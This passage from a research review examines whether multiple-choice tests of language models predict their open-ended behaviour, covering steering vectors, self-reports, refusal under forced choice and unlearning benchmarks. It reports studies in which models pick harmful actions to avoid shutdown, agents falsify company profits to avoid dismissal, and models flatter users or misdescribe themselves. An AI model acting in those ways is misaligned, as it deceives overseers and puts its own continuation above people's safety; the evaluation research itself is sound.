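| Coordination with other AIs | 0.15 / 0.30 / 0.75 | 0.58 / 0.26 / 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | 0.20 / 0.64 / 0.91 | 2.30 / 2.82 / 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.39 / 0.81 / 0.90 | 2.60 / 3.28 / 3.84 |
| Preference for immediate reward | 0.40 / 0.75 / 0.73 | 0.20 / 1.65 / 4.38 |
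| "Survival instinct" | 0.27 / 0.34 / 0.62 | 4.28 / 4.75 / 5.66 |
| Sycophancy | 0.54 / 0.69 / 0.62 | 0.26 / 0.58 / 1.26 |
| Refusal | 0.42 / 0.74 / 0.89 | 4.60 / 4.62 / 4.62 |

(The "survival instinct" label is misleading. GPT-4 gave high scores to answers that accepted being shut down, and the system prompt that went with this vector told the model to be happy about it.)

Some vectors clearly changed the text. Corrigibility, for example, moved in the intended direction in both formats. The refusal vector, however, more than doubled the probability of the refusing letter but did not change the written answers. The vector for immediate reward had the largest effect in free text, though adding it had no effect in multiple choice. Ranking the seven behaviours by how far they moved between subtracting and adding the vector gives a correlation of −0.07 between the rankings for the two formats.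 Seven behaviours measured on two different scales are limited evidence, but these figures don't suggest that a large effect on letters predicts a large effect on text.

Panickssery and colleagues see the results as generalisation to open-ended text, while a later paper by Hundia and colleagues describes the transfer as limited. "Limited" seems fairer for this table. The use of letter choices may not be the cause, though, because Panickssery and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on the same letter answers, and fine-tuning often changed the free text much more. The score for corrigibility rose from 2.82 to 6.49, and the score for accepting shutdown from 4.75 to 8.86. Fine-tuning worked better than adding the vector for five of the seven behaviours, though for sycophancy it backfired and the score fell to zero. A good deal of what a model learns from letter choices can therefore carry over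 to its writing, so part of the weak transfer must come from adding one fixed vector at modest strength. The researchers kept the strength modest because larger multiples made the text worse.

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* that multiple-choice tests make steering look more effective than it is. They used the same model and corrigibility vector, at double strength, with a system prompt that told the model never to let its user change it. They asked whether it would authorise a change to a more formal tone. The model chose (A), accepting the change, when the two options were listed, but without them it wrote that it could not change its tone "without proper authorization".

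This comparison is very clean, but it consists of one question and one randomly sampled reply in each format, with no unsteered reply alongside. Panickssery and colleagues also print a free-text reply to the same question, from the same model with the corrigibility vector at the same strength, in which the model authorises the change. The hostile system prompt apparently makes the difference. The vector may work in both formats but be strong enough to overcome a contrary instruction only when the prompt includes answer options.

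A single reply can also hide the effect of steering. In another example from Pres and colleagues, a model steered with a vector for short-sightedness had to complete a sentence about taking a new car now or a better one in a year. Steering made "immediate" as likely as "latter" to be the next word, at 0.39 each, whereas without it no short-sighted word was among the ten most likely. The model wrote "latter", which looks like a failure, but another random draw could have produced "immediate" and counted as a success.

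Pres and colleagues' larger test used 50 open-ended questions per behaviour. GPT-4 wrote one answer to each question that showed the behaviour and one that opposed it, and the researchers measured how steering changed the likelihood of both. They looked most closely at the quarter of the answers where the unsteered model had the weakest preference for the behaviour. In that quarter, the corrigibility vector lowered the rescaled log-likelihood of the opposing answers by 0.04 but did not raise that of the corrigible ones (−0.01). The short-sightedness vector lowered it for both kinds, by 0.05 and 0.02.

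These effects look small, but the units are hard to interpret and there is no multiple-choice result on the same scale, so the test can't show that the multiple-choice format inflated the effect of steering. The second result is also surprising given the table above, where the same kind of vector had the largest effect on free text. The model may have become more short-sighted in its own words without becoming more likely to produce GPT-4's wording.

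### Rebuilding the vector from written answers

If a letter-built vector has a weak effect on free text, the behaviour may simply be hard to steer there with any vector. To separate the two explanations, one has to compare it with a vector built from free text. Tan and colleagues define a ratio for this purpose, which they call relative steerability:

$$s_{\text{rel}} = \frac{s(v_A, D_B)}{s(v_B, D_B)}$$

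The ratio divides the effect in setting $B$ of a vector built in setting $A$ by the effect in $B$ of a vector built in $B$. Tan and colleagues used it to study changes to the system prompt and user message within multiple choice. Vectors often generalised well across these changes but usually lost some of their effect. The ratio would work equally well for a change from letters to free text.

Results from two papers allow a rough version of this comparison. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, followed the setup of Panickssery and colleagues but rebuilt the vectors for free text. They put a complete good or bad answer after each question, with no options, and took the state at the last token. For the four behaviours that appear in both papers, the table gives the difference in GPT-4's score between adding and subtracting the vector.

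| Behaviour | Built from letters (Panickssery and colleagues) | Built from written answers (Im and Li) |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Corrigibility | 2.40 | 2.28 |
| "Survival instinct" | 1.38 | 0.89 |
| Refusal | 0.02 | 0.40 |

The vectors built from letter choices did about as well as the others, except on refusal. The papers may differ in their test questions, grading and the length of their vectors, so the comparison could easily be quite inaccurate. Still, it suggests that the weak effects on free text in this old model had less to do with the letters than with the method or its strength.

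Im and Li were mainly interested in whether the mean difference is the best recipe. They prove that it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_+ - h_- - v\rVert^2$$

where $h_+$ and $h_-$ are the states for a good and a bad answer. In other words, no other single vector brings the bad states closer to the good ones on average. The theorem is about states, and says nothing about what the model goes on to write. In multiple choice, the mean difference beat three alternatives on all seven of their behaviours. In free text, it came first on four and second on three, behind a vector taken from a trained classifier.

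Im and Li conclude that their findings generalise to open-ended text. The mean difference remains a strong method there, but its lead is less secure than it looks from the count. On corrigibility, the classifier's vector moved the score by 7.58 points and the mean difference by 2.28. Averaged over all seven behaviours, the figures were 1.65 and 1.09. Im and Li tuned the strength of each vector in multiple choice but fixed it in free text, so some of the change in ranking may come from differences in the vectors' lengths.

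The mean difference can do much better than this in free text. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, tested it on five behaviours (corrigibility, hallucination, sycophancy, survival instinct and preference for immediate reward) in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B. To get written answers for building the vectors, they used system prompts that told each model to show a behaviour or its opposite. They then tried three places to take the state from:

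- the average over all the tokens of the answer, with the system prompt removed
- the last token of the answer, also with the system prompt removed
- the last token before the answer, with the system prompt still there

With the best layer and strength, vectors taken from the average over all tokens raised the behaviour score by a mean of 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1. Vectors taken from the token before the answer raised it by 0.60, and those from the last token of the answer by 0.36. Im and Li also used the last token of the answer, so comparing the two papers probably makes the letter-built vectors look better than they should.

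None of these free-text results used a vector built from letter choices. Hundia and colleagues tested their letter-choice vectors only on letter choices, and built new vectors from written answers for the free-text tests. Their results show that the method works in both formats, but not whether vectors built from letter choices would change what a model writes.

### What free text adds to the problem

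One-letter answers can't show whether steering makes a model's writing repetitive or adds invented facts. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, looked for these side effects by having 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters summarize conversations, news stories and scientific papers. They built mean-difference vectors from 100 pairs of texts that differed mainly in topic, sentiment, readability or toxicity.

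Steering controlled the topic, sentiment and readability of the summaries in models of every size. Toxicity appeared only at multipliers above about 2, probably because of the models' safety training. The summaries deteriorated at roughly the same strength, though less so in larger models. The models first invented facts that fitted the target, such as good news in a summary steered towards positive sentiment, and at higher strengths they repeated words associated with it.

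The useful range of multipliers can therefore be narrow. In Llama 1B, a multiplier of 1 raised the average sentiment of news summaries from −0.08 to 0.20, while asking for an optimistic summary raised it to 0.27. A multiplier of 2 raised it to 0.79. Combining steering with a prompt worked best. With a matching prompt, Gemma 12B needed a multiplier of only 0.5 to shift sentiment as much as a multiplier of about 1.5 did with steering alone.

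Grading only for the behaviour may miss the damage steering does to fluency. At a multiplier of 10, one of Hundia and colleagues' models wrote that it was ready to change its style and then kept repeating "What's gonna make it even better?" The grading model still gave this answer 3 out of 5 for corrigibility. The researchers therefore had it grade fluency separately and excluded any setting in which four or more of the 32 answers were not fluent.

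Steering can also weaken when both settings are free text. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) built vectors for 36 style traits from answers to short questions, such as how to improve one's public speaking, then used them to steer summaries and emails. Many traits came through more weakly, especially in summaries, and second-person writing transferred badly in both models, but tweet style came through more strongly than in the short answers. A different grading model scored the summaries and emails on a different scale, so part of the change may be due to grading. Even so, when a vector built from letter choices fails on a long email, the cause may be the email task rather than the use of letter choices.

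A vector can also transfer well but have an effect that varies with the setting. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, gave models questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and steered them to mention the hint in their written reasoning. In Gemma 3 12B, steering raised the share of responses that mentioned the hint by 26 percentage points on MMLU but by only 6 on GPQA. Vectors built on another dataset generally worked about as well as vectors built on the dataset being tested. In Qwen3.5 9B, vectors from two datasets where steering had no benefit still helped on a third. Without vectors built on the tested dataset for comparison, a researcher could easily have mistaken these differences between datasets for failures of transfer.

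### Predicting which layer to steer

Trying every layer and strength takes a lot of computation, so researchers look for measurements that predict whether steering will work. One is the discriminability index $d'$, which measures how well the training states for a behaviour and its opposite separate along the steering vector. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that datasets with better-separated states were easier to steer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) examines the same relationship in more detail.

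To calculate $d'$, one projects each state $a$ onto the line through the two group averages:

$$\kappa_a = 2\,\frac{(a-\mu)\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

Here $\mu$ is the midpoint between the averages. The scale puts the average state for the behaviour at 1 and the average for its opposite at −1. If $P^+$ and $P^-$ are the projected values for the two groups, then

$$d' = \frac{|\mathrm{mean}(P^+) - \mathrm{mean}(P^-)|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathrm{var}(P^+)+\mathrm{var}(P^-)\right)}}$$

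The numerator is always 2, so $d'$ depends only on how widely the values scatter around their averages. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a $d'$ of 2 means about 84% of the states lie on the correct side of the midpoint, and a $d'$ of 5 means more than 99% do.

Hundia and colleagues calculated $d'$ for 22 layers of each model and checked how much of the best possible improvement they could get by steering only at the layers where $d'$ was highest. With five strengths per layer, this takes 5 test runs for one layer or 15 for three, compared with 110 for all 22. The table gives the median share of the improvement over the 15 combinations of model and behaviour, leaving out any where steering did not help.

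| Vector built from | Highest-$d'$ layer | Best of the three highest |
|---|---|---|
| Letters, tested on letters | 83% | 97% |
| All answer tokens, tested on free text | 89% | 100% |
| Token before the answer, tested on free text | 80% | 99% |
| Last answer token, tested on free text | 33% | 90% |

So the diagnostic does carry over if one recalculates it from free-text states and tries three layers. Some cases were much worse than the medians, however. For hallucination in Llama, with vectors from the token before the answer, the three chosen layers reached 0.60 while the best layer reached 0.97. Hundia and colleagues also didn't compare $d'$ with the simpler rule of always steering at the same few middle layers. In multiple choice, the best layers for Llama and Qwen nearly all fell between 11 and 18, so that rule might have worked quite well.

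(The results for survival instinct may not describe the same behaviour in both formats. In the paper's multiple-choice example, the answer that counts as survival instinct is "Yes" to being unplugged, while in free text the system prompt for it tells the model to avoid shutdown.)

### Checking single answers

Hundia and colleagues also tried to use the projection to tell whether steering had worked on a particular answer. They steered the model, fed the finished answer back in without steering, and checked whether the state fell on the behaviour side of the midpoint. They scored this check with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the true label and about 0 for chance.

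In multiple choice, the check's scores were almost perfect (0.92 to 1.00) for preference for immediate reward, corrigibility and hallucination, where $d'$ was at least 5. The scores were between −0.07 and 0.30 for survival instinct and sycophancy, where $d'$ was at most 2.5.

Steering mostly failed in free text. In 12 of the 45 combinations of model, behaviour and vector type, every steered answer showed the behaviour, so the coefficient is undefined and the paper reports accuracy instead. These 12 include all the high scores. The other 33 range from −0.18 to 0.47, and only two are above 0.36, which Hundia and colleagues give as the limit of what chance would produce with so few answers.

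Poor separation can't fully explain the failure. The check failed for vectors built from the token before the answer, even though their $d'$ was between 5 and 29, higher than for most of the letter-built vectors. Their training states came from after the model had read an instruction to behave in a certain way but before it had written anything, while the test states came from the end of a finished answer. In multiple choice, the training and test states both come from the answer letter, so they are much more alike.

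The fixed midpoint may be another reason. Several of the free-text scores are exactly 0.00, which would happen if every answer fell on the same side of the midpoint. The answers that showed the behaviour could still have had higher projections than the ones that didn't, with the midpoint in the wrong place to separate them. A ranking measure such as AUROC would have detected this, but Hundia and colleagues tested only which side of the midpoint each answer was on.

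## What do multiple-choice safety and values tests say about open-ended conduct?

A factual question, such as what colour corn is, has the same correct answer in any format, but a proposition such as "the freer the market, the freer the people" has no agreed answer. Researchers put such propositions to language models to learn how the models tend to behave, so they can check an answer only against what the model does elsewhere.

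A refusal is a nuisance on a knowledge test, but it may be the behaviour that matters on a safety test. Many questions on safety and values tests also ask a model to describe itself, and the description can be false even if the model reads the question correctly and makes no error in selecting an option. For example, a model may agree that it tends to refuse ambiguous requests when it does not.

### Opinions in questionnaires and in essays

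In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) studied the Political Compass Test, an online quiz with 62 propositions like the one above, four degrees of agreement and no neutral option. Of 12 earlier studies that gave the quiz to language models, 10 used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four options. Without such prompts, all ten models in the new study often replied without picking an option, and four of them never picked one. In a sample of 100 such replies, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion in 95%, gave arguments for both sides in 63%, and refused to answer in only 6%.

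The researchers then had two models write blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts that took a clear stance on each proposition. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in writing, and Mistral 7B did the same with 23. Neither model showed the reverse pattern on any proposition.

Röttger and colleagues report that the written answers were generally more right-leaning and libertarian. But if every switch went from agreement to disagreement, the quiz's wording of each proposition determined the political direction of the switch. The models may have agreed more readily when choosing an option than when writing an essay. Slightly rephrasing the opening question also produced contradictory multiple-choice answers on 14 propositions for Mistral and 23 for GPT-3.5.

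Those models are old, but the quiz is still in use. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends it as a consistent and practical basis for large comparisons, but acknowledges that it misses much of what a model might express in open-ended text. The paper also cites evidence that models lean the same way on different questionnaires. This offers some reassurance about the questionnaires, but they could all agree and still fail to predict what a model writes.

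### Do models behave as they describe themselves?

Many studies of models' self-descriptions use human personality tests, so a mismatch with behaviour might only mean that human traits describe models poorly. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) avoids this problem by using 300 questions written about things models do, such as adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every question 30 times. The models rated the direct statements among these questions on a five-point scale, and those ratings gave five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

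Each model then replied five times to each of 20 ordinary user prompts, for a total of 2,500 replies. Three language models rated the replies, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The people's ratings had an average correlation of 0.51 with the language models' ratings, but only 0.09 with the tested models' self-descriptions (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18).

The result for guardedness is the most informative because people rated that trait most reliably. Their ratings had a correlation of −0.14 with the models' self-descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly above average. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, or 0.71 after correction for measurement error. But with only 25 models, the interval for the uncorrected figure runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and self-described verbosity hardly predicted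 how many words a model wrote (0.12).

Contreras also included short scenarios with four possible responses. These were meant to cover the same tendencies as the direct statements, but the two formats produced unrelated rankings of the models (average correlation −0.07). So part of the problem arises even when models are given options to choose from.

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models' scores on established human tests of sexism, racism and moral values with their behaviour in more realistic tasks: writing reference letters for men and women, recommending neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and giving advice on moral dilemmas. The test scores had weak or negative correlations with behaviour in the tasks. For sexism and racism, models with better test scores tended to do worse in the task. The tests correlated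 with each other much as they do in people, with a correlation of 0.47 between sexism and racism. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women trigger a trained caution that a request for a reference letter does not.

That explanation is plausible, but some of the measurements were poor. When the researchers reversed the order of the options, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test. The letters were scored by counting stereotyped words, and the list of "communal" words includes "her" and "him" but not "his". A letter that praises "her work" therefore scores as more communal than an otherwise identical letter that praises "his work", which could easily change the ranking of models. In the housing task, the models picked five neighbourhoods from a list of 20, so it was not really open-ended. It compares stating an attitude with acting on it, with a list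 of options both times.

A model's general description of itself might be wrong even if it can predict what it will do in a particular situation. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested this with 12 models (counting some twice, with and without reasoning) and nine behavioural evaluations. In the sycophancy evaluation, each model had to predict, for each school or university subject, how often it would abandon a correct answer when the user pushed back. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual rates over all nine evaluations.

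| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's report on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's choice of which of two situations would bring out more of the behaviour | 0.22 |
| The model's report on itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's report on "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
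| The average behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

The models' predictions therefore contained some information about how AI systems behave, but little that was specific to the model making them. For harmful behaviours, the models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in to pushback in any subject.

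The second row is a forced choice, which did much better than asking the model for a rate. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a comparison lets a model avoid stating an incriminating figure about itself. A well-chosen closed question can therefore be more informative than a direct one. Their sycophancy evaluation also uses multiple-choice questions from MMLU, so these results partly reflect the difference between describing a behaviour and doing it, not only the difference between choosing an answer and writing one.

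### Refusals that disappear

Self-descriptions tend to make models look better than they are, but forced choice can also make them look worse. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) used WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 four-option questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Without the options, Llama 3.1 8B refused in about 10% of its replies and Qwen3-8B in about 1%. When the models had to answer with a letter, they almost never refused, even on questions that Llama refused most of the time without options. Llama's letter answers to those questions were also about as accurate as its answers to the rest. The multiple-choice score therefore measures what a model knows, but hardly tests whether it would share that knowledge with a user.

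*When Choices Become Risks* (2026) tested 14 models and found that a model that refuses an open-ended request may not refuse the same request when it is posed as a forced choice. Good free-text results can therefore overstate a model's safety, as good questionnaire results can.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of matched questions in five models. Without options, the models scored 4.8 percentage points better on a test of social bias and 19.6 points better on sycophancy, but 9.2 points worse on MMLU. A test of factual recall showed no clear difference. Removing the options can therefore make a model look both better behaved and less knowledgeable.

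Gringras extracted the multiple-choice answers automatically but used a language model to grade the written ones, and attributes the gaps to the whole procedure, not to a change in the models' underlying safety. In the same project, detecting refusals by keywords instead of with a grading model would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. Epifantsev and colleagues counted open-ended refusals by searching for typical phrases, so their refusal rates are probably rough, but this seems unlikely to explain the near-total absence of refusals in multiple choice.

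The format can also change without the user noticing. Gringras tested a system that splits a task among several copies of a model and then combines their answers. The splitting usually removed the answer options, so most copies treated a multiple-choice question as an open one. On the sycophancy test, this made Claude Opus 4.6 do 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 do 18.8 points better. Averaging the results across models would have hidden most of these changes.

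### What happens inside when a refusal disappears

Epifantsev and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. They used a tuned lens (a logit lens with a trained correction for each layer) to track the probabilities of the correct letter and the word that usually opens a refusal. In Llama's multiple-choice runs, the letter's probability rose sharply between layers 15 and 18, while the refusal word's stayed near zero. In open-ended runs, the refusal word's probability rose gradually from about layer 11.

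They then computed a refusal direction, the average state on refused prompts minus the average state on answered ones, and measured its cosine similarity with the model's states. At layer 11 in Llama, the similarity for questions the model usually refused was 0.11 to 0.12 in open-ended form and about 0.035 in multiple choice, compared with about 0.03 for harmless prompts. Comparing states across formats is risky because the rest of the prompt changes too, so comparisons within each format are better evidence. Among open-ended prompts, the similarity was higher for questions that Llama refused more often, but it was about the same for all the multiple-choice prompts.

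The researchers conclude that a fast route to the answer letter suppresses refusal. To test this, they removed the ten attention heads that most raised the scores of the four answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of the refusal word rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Removing random heads from the same layers had little effect. In Qwen, removing the heads did not restore the refusal word.

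This shows that the heads have some influence in Llama, but the proposed explanation doesn't fit the order of the layers. The states already point away from refusal at layer 11, but the letter becomes readable only at layers 15 to 18, and a later layer cannot affect an earlier one before the model has produced a token. The removed heads are later still, in layers 24 to 31. Also, the refusal word, "I", was a reliable sign of refusal in Llama's ordinary open-ended replies, but a model that can no longer produce its letter properly might write "I" for other reasons.

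Another of their experiments points to an earlier cause. When Llama was given a question it usually refused, along with a list of answer options, the refusal word had a probability of about 0.5. Adding an instruction to answer with a letter reduced this to about 0.05. Both prompts listed the options, so the instruction must account for most of the difference. It probably changes how the model processes the prompt well before any letter is readable.

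However, refusal can still affect multiple-choice answers. In Anthropic's study of withheld answers, stating a harmful purpose activated a refusal feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which reduced its accuracy on two-option questions to about chance. The two studies used different models and prompts, and Anthropic's prompts made the harmful purpose explicit. Finding no sign of refusal in one set of multiple-choice prompts therefore doesn't show that it would be absent from another, let alone from free text.

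### A case where removing the options changed little

Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on the other side in *Survive at All Costs*. They wrote 1,000 scenarios in which an AI agent facing shutdown can either accept it or harm people to keep itself running. The prompt asked the model for a thought to show users and a hidden "inner" thought, with a choice in each. In one variation, they replaced the specific courses of action with two general ones (follow the law and ethics, or preserve yourself) and had the model describe what it would do. In another, they used 50 of the scenarios and listed no choices. A second model judged whether the described actions were harmful.

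| | No choices: harmful actions | General choices: harmful actions | General choices: risky inner choice | Specific choices: risky inner choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 86.1% | 86.4% | 43.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0% | 82.5% | 80.2% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 82.0% | 84.1% | 79.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct | 94.0% | 92.5% | 96.3% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 70.0% | 91.2% | 98.8% | 92.7% |

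Lu and colleagues compare the first two columns and conclude that listing the choices has little impact. For three of the models, the difference is at most about 2 points. This suggests that the models could come up with a harmful plan without being shown a list of bad options.

But the check used only 50 scenarios, so a rate of 82% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, and a moderate effect of the format could easily go unnoticed. The 21-point difference for GPT-5-Chat is too large to put down to chance. The paper also doesn't compare the formats case by case, and a model with rates of 82% and 84% in the two formats might reach the same verdict in only 66% of cases.

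The comparison also depends on which multiple-choice version is used. The last two columns use the same measure, and for DeepSeek, replacing specific choices with general ones doubled the rate. Comparing the open-ended rates with the main test instead would have made the formats look far apart for four of the five models. The wording of the options may therefore matter more than whether the prompt includes options at all.

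Even without answer choices, the model was still only describing a plan in a role-play that asked for its secret thoughts. In another experiment from the same paper, which was closer to conduct, four models managed a company's accounts with real tools and were told that continued losses would get them dismissed. In the years with losses, they reported false profits in 0% to 80% of runs, depending on the model and the year. With only five runs per model and a different scenario, these results neither confirm nor contradict the rates in the table.

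### The case for forced choice

Forced-choice tests are cheap to run, and their results are easy to reproduce. They may also be fairer to models that write badly. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied whether six models agree with users' opinions in 38 languages, including some, such as Khmer and Lao, that the models handle poorly. A written reply in those languages may be too garbled to tell whether it agrees with the user, and researchers might mistake the bad grammar for a problem with the model's values.

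Shah and colleagues wrote two replies to each prompt, one that agrees with the user and one that disagrees or declines. They scored each reply by the model's average log-probability per token, and counted the model as sycophantic on a prompt if the agreeing reply got the higher score. This produced more than a million comparisons across 38 languages, which would have been very hard for human graders to make.

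The method does solve the problem of garbled writing. However, a model that understands neither reply should prefer the agreeing one about half the time, unless something else, such as length, tips the balance. Averaged over the six models, the sycophancy rate was 27% in the languages with the most training data and 48% in those with the least. That rise is what one would expect if the models were losing the ability to tell the replies apart. The measure avoids mistaking poor writing for poor values, but it can still mistake poor reading for poor values. (Some models exceeded 70% on safety-critical topics in the least-covered languages, which guessing alone would not explain, though a difference in wording between the two replies might.)

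Comparing two prewritten replies also leaves out everything else the model could have written. Suppose the agreeing reply scores −2.0 per token, the other scores −2.1, and both are 30 tokens long. The model counts as sycophantic, but its probability of writing the agreeing reply word for word is about $10^{-26}$. Any particular reply of that length is improbable, so this is not a fault in itself. But the comparison doesn't measure how often the model would agree in its own words, ask what the user meant, or correct the facts while sparing the user's feelings. It also counts a tiny preference the same as an overwhelming one.

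A fixed pair of replies also doesn't cover what happens later in a conversation. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they measure a static preference, and that a model might disagree at first but give in under sustained pressure. They expect more sycophancy in real conversations than they measured. But Gringras, using different models and a different test, found less sycophancy in written answers than in multiple choice, so we can't safely assume that forced choice gives a lower bound.

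### Has a model forgotten, or does it only pick the wrong letter?

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as how to make a dangerous pathogen. According to *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026), researchers usually measure its success on the WMDP benchmark by taking the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer, and they treat lower accuracy as stronger forgetting.

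*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) shows how much depends on this choice. In one test of whether the removed knowledge could be recovered, a model scored 53.9% on the biology questions by multiple choice but 26.3% when the researchers graded its open-ended answers. The guessing formula from the human tests accounts for part of the gap. Solved for the share $K$ of answers that the model knew, it gives

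$$K = \frac{0.539 - 0.25}{0.75} \approx 0.385$$

so guessing could explain about 15 of the 28 points, with 12 left over. The paper warns that such tests may overstate how much knowledge remains because they raise multiple-choice accuracy alone. In another experiment, further training tended to bring unlearned models back to their original accuracy when the researchers scored letters, but not consistently when they scored the text of the options.

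Written answers don't reliably show how much hazardous knowledge a model retains. A model can fail to write a hazardous fact because it has lost the fact, because it can't retrieve it without a cue, or because it refuses. The results from Epifantsev and colleagues suggest that refusals are a serious complication on these questions. Multiple choice largely removes refusals from the measurement, which is useful to a developer who worries that the knowledge might still be inside the model, provided that nobody treats the score as a measure of what the model will tell users.

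Another weakness of the benchmark, whatever the format, is that a model could completely forget the texts it is supposed to forget and still answer many of the questions from other knowledge. *SHRED* (2026) searched those texts for long words from the correct answers. It found at least one for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity ones, and many of the matches were coincidences.

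### When a forced choice is the only evidence of behaviour

Interpretability researchers often name an internal direction after the behaviour it predicts. If a forced choice is the only behaviour they measured, the name may claim too much. Suppose that an internal measurement $I$ has a correlation of $r_{IC}$ with a model's choices, and that those choices have a correlation of $r_{CB}$ with its open-ended behaviour. The correlation between the internal measurement and the open-ended behaviour must then lie within

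$$r_{IC}\,r_{CB} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{IC}^2)(1-r_{CB}^2)}$$

With an excellent internal measurement ($r_{IC}=0.9$) and the average of 0.09 that Contreras found between self-description and behaviour, the range is −0.35 to 0.52. Even the sign is unknown. To guarantee a positive correlation, the choices would have to correlate with open-ended behaviour above 0.44. (The figure from Contreras concerns differences between models, while most internal measurements compare prompts within one model, so this is only an illustration.)

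Lu and colleagues built a steering vector from written answers that did or did not express self-preservation, then added it to three small models. The models picked the harmful option more often when steered in one direction and less often when steered in the other. The researchers describe this as a promising way to mitigate the misbehaviour. But in the steering experiment they measured only how often the models chose the harmful option, and none of the three models was among the five that they tested without listed choices. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the vector changes which option these models pick in shutdown scenarios, but it does not show that an agent steered in this way would stop falsifying the accounts.

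Multiple-choice prompts can also miss a mechanism that a model has. Someone who searched for refusal components using only WMDP's lettered questions might find almost none in Llama 3.1 8B and conclude that the model has no internal safeguard against answering them. The open-ended runs show that it has one, though it is unreliable. Researchers can't apply a single correction for the format either, because the direction of the bias varies. Models looked better than they behaved when they described themselves, worse on Gringras's bias and sycophancy tests, and about the same in most of Lu and colleagues' comparisons.

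## How can a researcher test whether a finding carries over?

A probe or steering vector found with answer letters may reflect the concept a researcher cares about, the multiple-choice format, or both. Psychologists have the same problem with tests, and a design from 1959 is still a good way to separate the concept from the format.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat every test as a combination of a trait (what the test is supposed to measure) and a method (how the test measures it). Both affect the scores, and a researcher who measures only one trait with one method cannot separate their effects. Campbell and Fiske therefore measure several traits, each with several methods, and arrange all the correlations in a table called the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

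Measurements of the same trait by different methods should agree (convergent validity). Measurements of different traits should agree less, even when they use the same method (discriminant validity). A test can therefore fail because it correlates too strongly with a test of something else.

One of their examples comes from a 1934 study of schoolchildren. The children's ratings of each other's courtesy and honesty had a correlation of 0.74, but their courtesy ratings had a correlation of only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The test had a reliability of only 0.28, but correcting for attenuation raises the 0.13 only to about 0.27. The ratings seem to reflect the children's general impressions of each other more than any particular trait.

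Stevens and Clauser, in *Multitrait-Multimethod Comparisons of Selected and Constructed Response Assessments of Language Achievement*, applied the design to multiple-choice and written tests of language skills. In the first of two samples of about 4,000 pupils, scores from different formats had an average correlation of 0.37, whether they were for the same skill or different skills. Scores for different skills in the same format had an average correlation of 0.64. The pupils took the written test in a later school year, which probably lowered the agreement between formats, but the researchers' rough correction for this raised 0.37 only to 0.53. Each pupil's written scores also came from a single essay, so the marker's general impression of it could have affected them all.

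Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a scoring format predicted similar model rankings more strongly than testing the same concept did (regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). The clearest divide was between benchmarks graded by a language model and all the others. Multiple-choice benchmarks did not separate cleanly from written-answer benchmarks graded by exact matching, so the grading method may matter more than whether the model writes its answer. But the benchmarks also differ in many other ways, because nobody designed them as matched sets.

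### A matrix of probe accuracies

To use this design on internal findings, a researcher can train a probe on each combination of trait and format, then test each probe on all of them. For example, the traits could be truth and politeness. The truth items are factual questions followed by a right or wrong answer, and the politeness items are customers' messages followed by a polite or rude reply. Each item has a multiple-choice version, where the prompt lists two options and the answer is a letter, and a text version, where the prompt lists no options and the answer is in words.

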